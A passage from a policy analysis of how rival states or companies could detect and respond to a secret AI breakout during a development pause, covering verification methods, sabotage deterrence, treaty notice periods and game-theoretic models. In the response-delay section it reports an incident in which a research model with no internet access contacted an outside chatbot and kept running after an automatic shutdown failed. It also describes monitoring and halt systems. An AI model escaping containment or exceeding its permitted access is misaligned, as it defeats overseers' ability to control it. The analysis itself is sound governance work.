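Records of computing use could narrow the search. Suppose B's data centre has 100,000 chips, which supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. B gives A a log of every job, and A verifies jobs that account for 95% of those chip-hours. The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours would keep 5,000 chips busy all month. That might be far too little to train a frontier model but enough to test many research ideas.

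A therefore needs to know more than the totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it isn't enough to verify how much computing went into training a model, or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference (running a finished model). Running an artificial researcher is inference, and so is running a customer service chatbot. B could replace chatbots with artificial researchers without changing the split between training and inference.

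Cloud providers can probably detect secret work by their own customers more reliably. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that a provider could likely detect developers who rearrange their work to avoid regulation. That is useful when the provider has no stake in the customer's secret, but if B's government controls both the provider and the customer, A can't rely on the provider to report anything.

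### Spies, hackers and whistleblowers

Human sources can tell A what B's computers are for. A source who attends B's planning meetings might report a breakout before it begins, but A can't place one in the right meeting at short notice. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because, although technical collection will become cheap, AI will also fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. It also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their agents, so good sources may become harder to run as they become more valuable.

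Intelligence services can steal the models themselves by hacking. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China couldn't try out Anthropic's Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A stolen model is excellent evidence for a rival trying to measure a lead, since analysts can run their own tests on it, but the theft also removes much of that lead.

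This channel probably works better for China than for the United States. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found this vulnerability even in the new American data centres then costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Chinese companies are likely to be harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Some Chinese companies publish their models, which helps the United States, but a company attempting a breakout would be unlikely to publish its best one. Under a matching commitment, Washington might therefore have a much longer detection lag than Beijing, which would give it more reason to refuse the deal.

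Whistleblowers are the least expensive means of detection, and could expose a hidden site as well as hidden research. They are also the least predictable, because an engineer might come forward in the first week or never, and the risk of doing so is much greater in some countries than in others.

### How much is ready

Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods for checking where AI chips are, whether a known data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether a model that one country shows another for testing is the real one. They assumed that a well-funded state would try to defeat the checks and that governments badly wanted an agreement. They concluded that verification is likely to be feasible under those conditions, even if countries need it very soon, but that most of the methods first need years of research and development.

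Physical inspection is the main exception. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also have strong precedents, and according to the survey, intelligence from human sources should be ready in under a year. The survey recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and covert sites may be hard to detect.

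Methods for seeing what chips are doing are further from ready. In one design, a secure processor next to each AI chip could record parts of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. A could check B's computing logs by re-running a sample of the jobs. But neither side would want to give the other sensitive code, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, and nobody has built one. Chips that report their own location need better protection for the secret keys that identify them.

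Power consumption alone doesn't reliably show what a chip is doing when a state is trying to mislead the observer. Classifying the chip's work becomes more promising if A gets temporary access to B's code and can learn what honest work looks like. Testing B's best model is also difficult, because chips with the necessary privacy features may not be secure enough against a state, and the science of evaluating models is still young.

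The survey concentrates on the first, large stage of training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements might later have to cover post-training or inference, and an agreement on automated research probably would have to. The surveyed methods that are closest to ready therefore address hidden chips much better than hidden research.

Two more years of work have done little to change this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that none of the main verification technologies was mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. A government seeking a reliable international deal now would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate for equipment to monitor declared data centres, which it says would take one to two years to prepare.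 Even that could be too late, because the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a range of one to ten years for companies to build AI smarter than humans.

### Estimates of the time to detection

The available estimates mostly concern how large a secret programme could get before anyone was sure of it, which is only indirect evidence of how long it would stay hidden. The closest to an estimate of detection lag is in a passage from the AI Futures Project, quoted under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The group assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States, that both governments act competently, and that Washington follows the group's recommended policies. It estimates that China could then get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous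 evidence of a violation.

On those assumptions, the detection lag for chip diversion is at least a year if A insists on unambiguous evidence, though A might have strong suspicions much earlier. The estimate stops when the deal begins, so it leaves out what A could learn once the chips were running. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and they still report substantial uncertainty.

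The group's median estimate for the diverted chips was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. This is more than the million now unaccounted for because the scenario's deal comes in 2029, when there would be many more chips in the world. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

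One reader doubted that such a small share was safe. By the reader's estimate, a human brain performs about as much computation as one H100, or less, so 1.5 million H100s could in principle run more than a million minds. The estimate is little evidence that anyone knows how to write the software, but it shows why a small share is reassuring only if progress needs a lot of computing. Plan A is meant to keep that true by letting the open projects grow mainly by adding chips, because a secret project could use their leaked algorithms but not their chips. Its proponents also worry much more about secret projects if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, when B would already have an AI that is good at research to hide.

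*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) models secret training runs that have to finish within two years, and calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites involved. A two-year horizon is sensible for a slow programme with few chips, but it would be useless against the two-month breakout in the table above.

An invented case shows how such a calculation turns into time. Suppose 1,000 buildings in B use enough power to be worth checking, and ten of them contain secret chips. If inspectors choose buildings at random, never repeat a visit and always recognise a secret site,

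chance of missing all ten after n visits ≈ (1 − n/1,000)^10.

The inspectors need about 67 visits for an even chance of success and about 260 for a 95% chance. At five visits a week, that takes 13 weeks and one year, respectively. If satellite images and power data first reduced the list to 100 buildings without dropping any of the ten, 25 visits over five weeks would give a 95% chance.

The chance of detection A needs depends on what B stands to gain. The power-monitoring paper uses a standard result from inspection theory: a rational state cheats only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter B. If the gain is nine times the penalty, A needs a 90% chance. A decisive lead might be worth so much to B that no realistic inspection rate would deter it, and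 an inspection counts as detection only if it happens before B has won.

### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to raise the penalty instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will disable a rival's project before it can gain a monopoly on superintelligence, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme case with missiles. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea has spread beyond theory papers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a call for the United States to start preparing drills.

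Sabotage under MAIM has to happen before the rival succeeds, so states must judge unfinished work, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states are likely to misjudge a rival's progress because they would mainly watch chips, data centres and computing power. The decisive advance might instead be a new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data.

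The article's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than American companies were using, and attributed part of the saving to better algorithms. This is good evidence that a rival can misjudge progress by counting chips, but weaker evidence about secret programmes, because DeepSeek was a known company that announced its own result. Since it wasn't hiding, American officials may have lacked analysis as much as information.

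Speed is the more serious objection to a conditional commitment, because even if A watches the right things, B could move from a breakthrough to a decisive advantage before A understands what it has seen. The article also points out that development takes place at many companies and sites, which strains intelligence agencies' resources, and that spying can itself raise tensions. A spy who can see how far B has got can often steal what B has learned, so B can't tell whether A is checking for danger or trying to catch up.

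Errors in either direction could be disastrous. A might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely, since a government that thinks it may soon lose permanently has a reason to strike on weak evidence. B can foresee this and may decide to strike first.

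The case for MAIM is stronger if a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI, and there are reasons to think it would. A project trying to outpace the rest of the world would need an enormous number of chips, which would be heavily used while serving few customers. Leading scientists might stop publishing or change jobs, and Hendrycks and his co-authors include scientists' professional activities among the things to watch. They also want states to develop ways of telling destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. For the threat to work, B only has to think exposure is likely enough, not certain.

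That argument works well for a dedicated national project on its own site, but badly for a company like Anthropic, which uses the same models to serve customers and to write the code for their successors. Such a company could move from civilian use to a breakout by gradually changing how it divides its chips. This matters less the better A can see inside the company, but MAIM's supporters expect rivals to watch each other mainly by espionage, and AI-assisted verification is still some way off.

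Sabotage also needs better evidence than most other responses do. If A resumes its own research because of a false alarm, it can pause again later, but it can't undo a missile strike. The extra months A spends confirming a breakout are part of its detection lag, so the lag for the same breakout may be longer if A has threatened sabotage than if it has promised to resume research.

### Advice to intelligence agencies

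The Institute for Progress assumes that a deal may come before the technology to verify it. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the certifying that the other side was complying. The institute wants the agencies to find out where foreign rivals have large amounts of computing power and how those rivals use it, much as the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain.

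For China in particular, it recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI direct more intelligence collection at regulators, company executives, research leaders, the companies' computer systems and chip firms. The agencies would put their China technology teams in one place under common leadership. Analysts would get access to all the raw intelligence on these targets, and specialists from private AI companies would help them interpret it. They would warn senior officials when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk, or when someone was evading export controls or breaking a commitment.

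Much of this advice concerns interpretation, which is sensible after the DeepSeek surprise. An analyst who sees the electricity data, the intercepted message and the chip order together might reach in days a conclusion that would take three separate agencies months. But the institute doesn't estimate how much time its proposals would save, and the proposals help less with the last step, getting others to accept the finding. A government that learns of a secret programme from a spy can't publish the proof without endangering the spy, and allies may be reluctant to give up an agreement on that government's word alone.

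The institute also wants the agencies to help American AI companies keep foreign spies out, and to mislead the ones who get in. That would protect the American lead and make stolen models less of a problem. Under a matching commitment, the same measures would also lengthen China's detection lag, so Beijing would need another way to check that American companies had stopped.

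## How fast can rivals respond once they know?

Detecting a breakout helps A only if A then responds. The strategist Fred Iklé made this argument about nuclear weapons in his January 1961 essay "After Detection—What?", when the American debate was mostly about how to detect violations. He wrote that detection, however likely, won't deter a country "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*).

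Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might take political action, take military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement, or go further than that. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on a cautious violator than on an adventurous one, and that the injured country might not want to risk its other long-term policies over a violation that had already happened.

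Threatening to restore the military balance isn't much of a deterrent either, because a cheater gets ahead if it goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured country to show that it would do more than restore the balance, even if that meant higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race.

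With AI, A may not even catch up. Suppose B works at three times the ordinary pace while A is paused, and A needs a month to detect this and half a month to restart. By then B has gained 4.5 months of ordinary progress. If A also reaches three times the ordinary pace, it stays 4.5 months behind. To catch up at that pace, A needs B to stop for a month and a half, so an adequate response has to include getting B to stop as well as restarting A's own work.

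### Where the response delay goes

Once A accepts the evidence, it has to confirm how far B has got, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Confirming matters because the right response to two weeks of small experiments may be wrong for a nearly finished model. (Establishing whether B cheated at all is still part of the detection lag.)

Within a single company, responding to a problem can take much longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about ten times as long as detection took, until someone stopped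 it by hand.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster system now in place, which connects every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The decision can take much longer. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, so nobody has to prove the danger before acting.

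Governments rarely have such a rule, and they often need to convince other governments first. Iklé thought the evidence of a violation had to "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts says the Reagan administration failed to meet that standard when it accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies concluded they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments probably find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator.

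Countries have even less reason to hurry when a violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A response that depends on many countries could therefore stall even if all of them accept that an AI breakout happened.

### Comparing the responses

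The delays in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it does to B | Does it restore A's position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks if A is ready, otherwise months | Nothing directly | No, but it can stop the gap growing |
| Demanding an explanation or inspection | Hours for an answer, days or weeks for a visit | May make B stop | Only if B stops and lets A catch up |
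| Export controls and sanctions | Months or longer | Slows the supply of new chips | Rarely in time |
| Government order to a company | Under a minute to carry out, possibly months to authorise | Stops B's work | Yes, if A may catch up meanwhile |
| Sabotage | Days if A already has access, otherwise months | Delays B, whose staff keep what they know | Partly, if B doesn't retaliate |

The easiest response is for A to ask B for an explanation. In September 2026, the White House announced steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could bring a first answer within hours. It would be most useful after a false alarm, when B can explain its unusual electricity use and invite someone to check. If B were in the middle of a breakout, it would deny everything, and A would lose time waiting for its answer.

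A should therefore set a deadline for an answer. The United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent commission for compliance questions from 1972, yet they still argued for years about the radar at Krasnoyarsk. In a fast AI breakout, a delay that long would leave rivals too little time to respond.

Sanctions have a better record than their reputation suggests, but they take time. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then reversed its decision before the notice period ended. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. North Korea still left the treaty ten years later. An export ban on chips would do little about the chips B already has. If B can use them to gain a decisive lead in two months, the ban matters only as a threat beforehand. A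 ban already in force can't be much of a threat, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates.

If A and B are companies in the same country, their government could order B to stop. OpenAI's switch suggests that B could obey within a minute, so the legal process would be the slow part. In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Until such a law exists, officials would have to rely on existing powers, and B could challenge the order in court. An order also can't bind a company abroad, and it is useless if B's own government is behind the breakout.

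Sabotage could be faster than sanctions if A already had access to B's systems. AI Frontiers questions whether even sabotage would be fast enough for the most extreme takeoffs, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined lasting minutes, hours or days. In a slower breakout, A would have time to attack but might misjudge what it was attacking, which is the problem critics of MAIM emphasise.

### What a paused developer must keep ready

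Resuming development is the only response A can carry out alone, although its government may not want the race to restart. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a restart involves.

The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models for two weeks. When the company announced this on 18 August, a significant number of jobs had not yet moved to more secure systems, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

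The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, so a job that takes 35 seconds to stop may have to wait 11 days to start again. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the security gap and then have testers attack the system again, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

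Eleven days is an imperfect guide to A's restart time. OpenAI had to repair its systems, so a developer with sound ones might restart sooner. But OpenAI still had its chips and staff, and A might have lost its own after a year-long pause, which could make its restart slower.

The dates also show how hard it is to follow a rival's pause from outside. OpenAI disclosed its second pause on 25 September, five days after it began. On 23 October, about three weeks after the pause had ended, OpenAI said it had resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI hadn't promised to keep anyone informed. But a company that had paused on condition that OpenAI did, and had waited for that announcement before resuming, would have stayed paused about three weeks too long.

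To restart quickly, A needs chips with power and cooling already in place. The fastest build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12, according to figures from Epoch AI in Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. During the pause, A can use its chips to serve customers, as long as its contracts let it take them back at short notice.

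A also needs a saved copy of its best model, training code that still runs on its current machines, and people who know how to use both. Small training runs would keep those people in practice, if the agreement allows any. In August, OpenAI similarly continued smaller-scale training and tests while its largest run was on hold.

Paperwork could also delay the restart. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A can write most of this during the pause and keep it up to date. A also has to set aside computing power for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. If A forgets to plan for this, it will restart more slowly than it expected, while B may not be monitoring anything.

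### Notice periods

A treaty could delay a response by more time than all of these preparations save. Many treaties let a member withdraw only after a notice period, during which it remains bound. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. That would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

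The table's last column shows how far B would get at three times the ordinary pace if A gave notice on the first day of the breakout and stayed paused until the notice period ended.

| Agreement | Notice period | B's gain, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, New START, NPT | 3 months | 9 |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 12 |
| START | 6 months | 18 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Paris Agreement | 12 months | 36 |
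| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 24 months | 72 |

Even the shortest of these periods would give B more than the six-month lead assumed to be decisive in earlier examples. But Finke was planning for a different danger, in which a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. If construction takes at least four months, members who give notice when it begins are free to act by the time it ends. This works if they notice the construction promptly, but a member that cheats in its existing data centres doesn't have to build anything.

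An agreement therefore needs a separate rule that lets A suspend its obligations immediately after a breach. General treaty law already allows suspension after a sufficiently serious breach, but two governments could argue for months about what is serious enough. Russia suspended its participation in New START without waiting for agreement on that question, alleging that the United States wasn't complying. Allowing suspension on an allegation makes a fast response possible, but a party that wants to leave anyway could use the allegation as a pretext.

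When nobody is cheating, longer notice of withdrawal gives diplomats time to change a government's mind, as happened with North Korea in 1993. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

Suppose there is a 1% chance that B starts a breakout in any given month. A's monitoring catches 80% of breakouts in the month they start, and raises a false alarm in 5% of months without a breakout. In 10,000 such months, B would start 100 breakouts, and A would catch 80 of them and get 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 months. Only 80 of A's 575 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 14% chance of a real breakout.

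A could wait for a second alarm from an independent, equally accurate source. That source would confirm 64 of the 80 real breakouts and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 72% of confirmed alarms would be real. But if the second source takes another month, B, working at three times the usual pace, would make three more months of ordinary progress, which is half of a six-month lead. A would also catch only 64% of breakouts instead of 80%.

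Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. If B opens a large data centre for its chatbots, the building may cause a false alarm in satellite pictures and its electricity use may cause another in grid data. Suppose a false alarm from the first source makes a false alarm from the second 50% likely, instead of 5%. After two alarms, the chance of a real breakout is then only about 21%, so A has learned very little in a month.

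The answer also depends on how much A trusted B to begin with. If A thinks there is a 10% chance of a breakout each month, there is a 64% chance that a single alarm is real. Two allies can see the same alarm and honestly disagree about whether to act, and more satellite pictures of the same building won't settle their disagreement.

Whether a 14% chance is enough depends on what A plans to do. If the only choice is to act or not, acting makes sense when missing a real breakout would be more than about six times as bad as responding to a false one. That could easily be true if A's response is to resume research for a few weeks, but it is much less likely to be true of a missile strike, since a mistake could start a war. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it suspected of weapons work, and Roberts notes that it apparently never persuaded its critics that the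 suspicion was right.

A can prepare while it waits for more evidence. After the first alarm, it can use the hotline, demand an inspection, take back chips from customers and update its safety documents. If a restart takes two weeks and the second alarm comes a month after the first, A can prepare early and restart the day the second alarm arrives. If A waited until then to start preparing, B, working at three times the ordinary pace, would gain another month and a half of ordinary progress before A restarted. A should tell B what it is doing, because from outside these preparations look like the start of a breakout by A.

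### Automatic responses

A could save the time it spends deciding by committing in advance to respond automatically to an alarm. This should also deter B better, because B can't hope to talk A out of responding or wait for A's allies to lose interest.

But false alarms would soon wreck an agreement that worked this way. Suppose A and B are both honest, each watches the other with the monitoring described above, and each automatically resumes development after one alarm. The chance that they get through a year without a false alarm on either side is 0.95^24, or about 29%. A single false alarm could lead both to resume, because once A resumes, B's monitoring may correctly report that A has broken the agreement. If each side waits for two independent alarms, the chance rises to about 94%, but each responds to a real breakout a month later.

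An automatic system can also fail to act when it should, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. The company designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. That default is safe for a company worried about its own models, but a company worried about a rival has no equally safe option. If A resumes whenever B's monitoring data stop arriving, a broken cable can restart the race. If A stays paused, B can cut the cable and begin its breakout while A waits.

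Nuclear planners faced a similar problem with missiles that had to launch before an attack destroyed them. According to a passage on the blog Isegoria, a system able to react within fifteen minutes may deter an enemy, but it "poses an awful choice whenever we think we have warning" and aren't sure. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos allowed more time to think because they could survive the attack. Better warning and better protection could partly substitute for each other, and they competed for the same money. Similarly, if A's networks could withstand whatever B is likely to do first, A could wait for the second alarm.

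Automatic sabotage would be the most dangerous arrangement. AI Frontiers mentions possible sabotage plans that activate without a further decision. If a false alarm set one off, nobody could notice the error before the attack, and the victim would have strong reason to retaliate.

Some proposals would give A a gentler way to stop B. Finke describes a scheme in which the members of an agreement jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt another's development by withholding its key. This would stop B quickly without destroying anything, and B might lose only a few days' work in a false alarm. Finke's recommendations assume no such system exists. If one did, A could also use it to delay a rival that had done nothing wrong, and B would have the same power over A.

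## Does the response window stay open during a pause?

During a pause that lasts for years, the time available to respond to a breakout can shrink even if both sides comply. But slow detection hardly matters in the simplest theory of how rivals keep agreements.

### The ordinary repeated game

Suppose A and B face the same choice every day, for ever. Each earns C a year while both hold back, T a year while it cheats undetected, and R a year once both are racing. B discounts the future at a rate of r a year, so it cares less about a payoff the longer it has to wait for it. If A takes D years to notice that B is cheating, B earns T for D years and R from then on. Averaged over time and discounted, this is no better than complying as long as

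T × (1 − e^(−rD)) + R × e^(−rD) ≤ C,

which rearranges to

D ≤ (1/r) × ln((T − R)/(T − C)).

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1 and r = 5%, the longest tolerable lag is about 23 years, because B gains only 0.7 a year until A notices and then loses 1.5 a year forever. Even if B is much more impatient, with r = 50%, A has 2.3 years to notice.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that sufficiently patient players can also sustain cooperation when lags vary unpredictably in length. In the simplest case, every report arrives within two months. The players then treat January, April and July as one game, February, May and August as a second, and March, June and September as a third. In April each player reacts only to what happened in January, which everyone has seen by then. None of the three games has a lag, but the next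 move in each is three months away, so the players need more patience than if they saw everything at once.

The proofs also cover lags with no upper limit and a small chance that a report never arrives. But they require each report to carry a date, like a postmark. A's evidence may not have one, since a picture of a busy data centre doesn't show when B started cheating.

Faster reporting can even make cooperation harder. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that this happens when players' evidence about each other is unreliable and the interest rate is low. If players observe each other perfectly, a shorter lag helps cooperation in the same way as a lower interest rate. Evidence gathered over a longer period is less likely to mislead, so players who wait for it punish each other by mistake less often. A gets the same benefit when it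 waits for a second alarm.

This assumes that A can still hurt B when it finds out that B has cheated. If B gains a decisive lead after 12 months, a response in month 13 takes nothing away from B. B then earns 3.2 forever instead of 2.5, so it cheats however patient it is. Even if A can respond instantly, the longest tolerable lag falls from 23 years to one.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to end the game by attacking. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. An AI pause has a similar constraint, which can tighten during the pause.

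### How a follower catches a paused leader

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a pause between two countries, a leader (A) and a follower (B). B starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if A stood still. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, along with the assumption that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months.

B needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap because part of its progress comes from A. B does its own research, but it also benefits from diffusion, meaning that it picks up ideas developed at A's frontier. Each month,

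B's progress = own research + δ × gap,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes in a month. If B's own research runs at a constant speed a, and the gap is G when A stops, then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

For example, suppose the gap G is 6 months of progress, and B has been keeping pace with A by making 0.2 months of progress a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and the catch-up time is about 12 months. B starts quickly but slows as the gap shrinks. When half the gap is gone, diffusion supplies only 0.4 and B's total pace has dropped to 0.6. Just before B catches up, its pace is about 0.2, because there is almost nothing left to copy.

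In the full model, research also speeds up as models improve and computing power grows. Diffusion then has to supply 81% of B's progress at the start to fit the two borrowed figures. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends on how far behind B is. In the simpler version above, it would be 94% if B were four months behind and 58% if B were eight.

During the pause, A and B stop making their models more capable but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability, so if B cheats a year into the pause, its own research starts at twice the speed it would have had on the first day, and after two years at four times that speed. In the model, diffusion doesn't depend on B's chips, so the catch-up time falls more slowly than B's research speeds up, from 12 months at the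 start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

An outsider comparing the two countries' best models wouldn't notice any of this, because the capability gap hasn't changed. A detection standard that was good enough at the start can also become inadequate without anyone relaxing it. Suppose the agreement requires A to be able to detect cheating within a year. If B starts cheating in month 12 and A finds out ten months later, A has met the standard, but B overtook A more than a month before that.

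### The two conditions on monitoring

To find out when the shrinking window breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out everything except these deductions. Its probability rises with the number of countries that advance.

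| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These are the T, C and R of the repeated game, but as totals instead of yearly flows. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and end up with 1.0.

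With monitoring, inspectors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. A's response window of w months is B's catch-up time minus A's response delay, which the main example sets to zero. The chance that inspectors find nothing within that window is e^(−mw). If they find B's breakout within the window, A restarts and both countries get the racing payoff. If they don't, B gets 3.2.

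Monitoring deters B if the gamble is worth no more to it than complying:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires e^(−mw) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.682, so m × w must be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

Both countries also have to be willing to pay for it. Monitoring at rate m costs each of them 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The most they will accept is therefore m = 1.5/27 = 0.0556, at which inspectors take 18 months on average to discover a breakout. Combining the two conditions gives

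w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

This is the critical window. If A has less time than this to respond, the burden of monitoring well enough to deter B outweighs the agreement's benefits.

| Month of the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
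| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the two countries can't sustain the agreement. In month 24 monitoring could still deter B, but it would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 each can get by racing. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because both countries will advance if each expects the other to.

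The pause in this example is meant to last 36 months, and the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years. Ending a pause early would give up much of its benefit, because the safety research that countries continue during the pause makes later development less dangerous. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race at full speed, 27% after a 12-month mutual pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its takeoff. If B goes on to complete its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

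### Why a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter

At the start of the pause, inspectors need a detection rate of only 0.0319 per month. At that rate, they would take about 31 months on average to discover a breakout. B needs 12 months to catch up, so they have just a 32% chance of finding it in time. B still complies because getting caught would lower its payoff by 1.5, while cheating successfully would raise it by only 0.7. The expected gain and loss balance when the chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

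By that standard, even the 32-month wait for a report on the Soviet SS-23s looks almost adequate, but one case can't establish a detection rate.

But if B tries anyway, it has a 68% chance of success. B might try because it underestimates the inspectors, or because its leaders value control more highly than A supposed. Deterrence depends on B's beliefs and preferences, which A has to guess, but the 68% applies to any breakout that starts on the first day, whatever B's reasons.

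Reducing that figure to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth. Even if the countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time. The unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to below 8 before they could reach 10% without spending more than that gain. A government that cares mainly about surviving an attempted breakout may reasonably refuse an agreement even if, by this calculation, it would deter one.

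### What moves the date

The last month in which the countries can sustain cooperation varies widely with the inputs.

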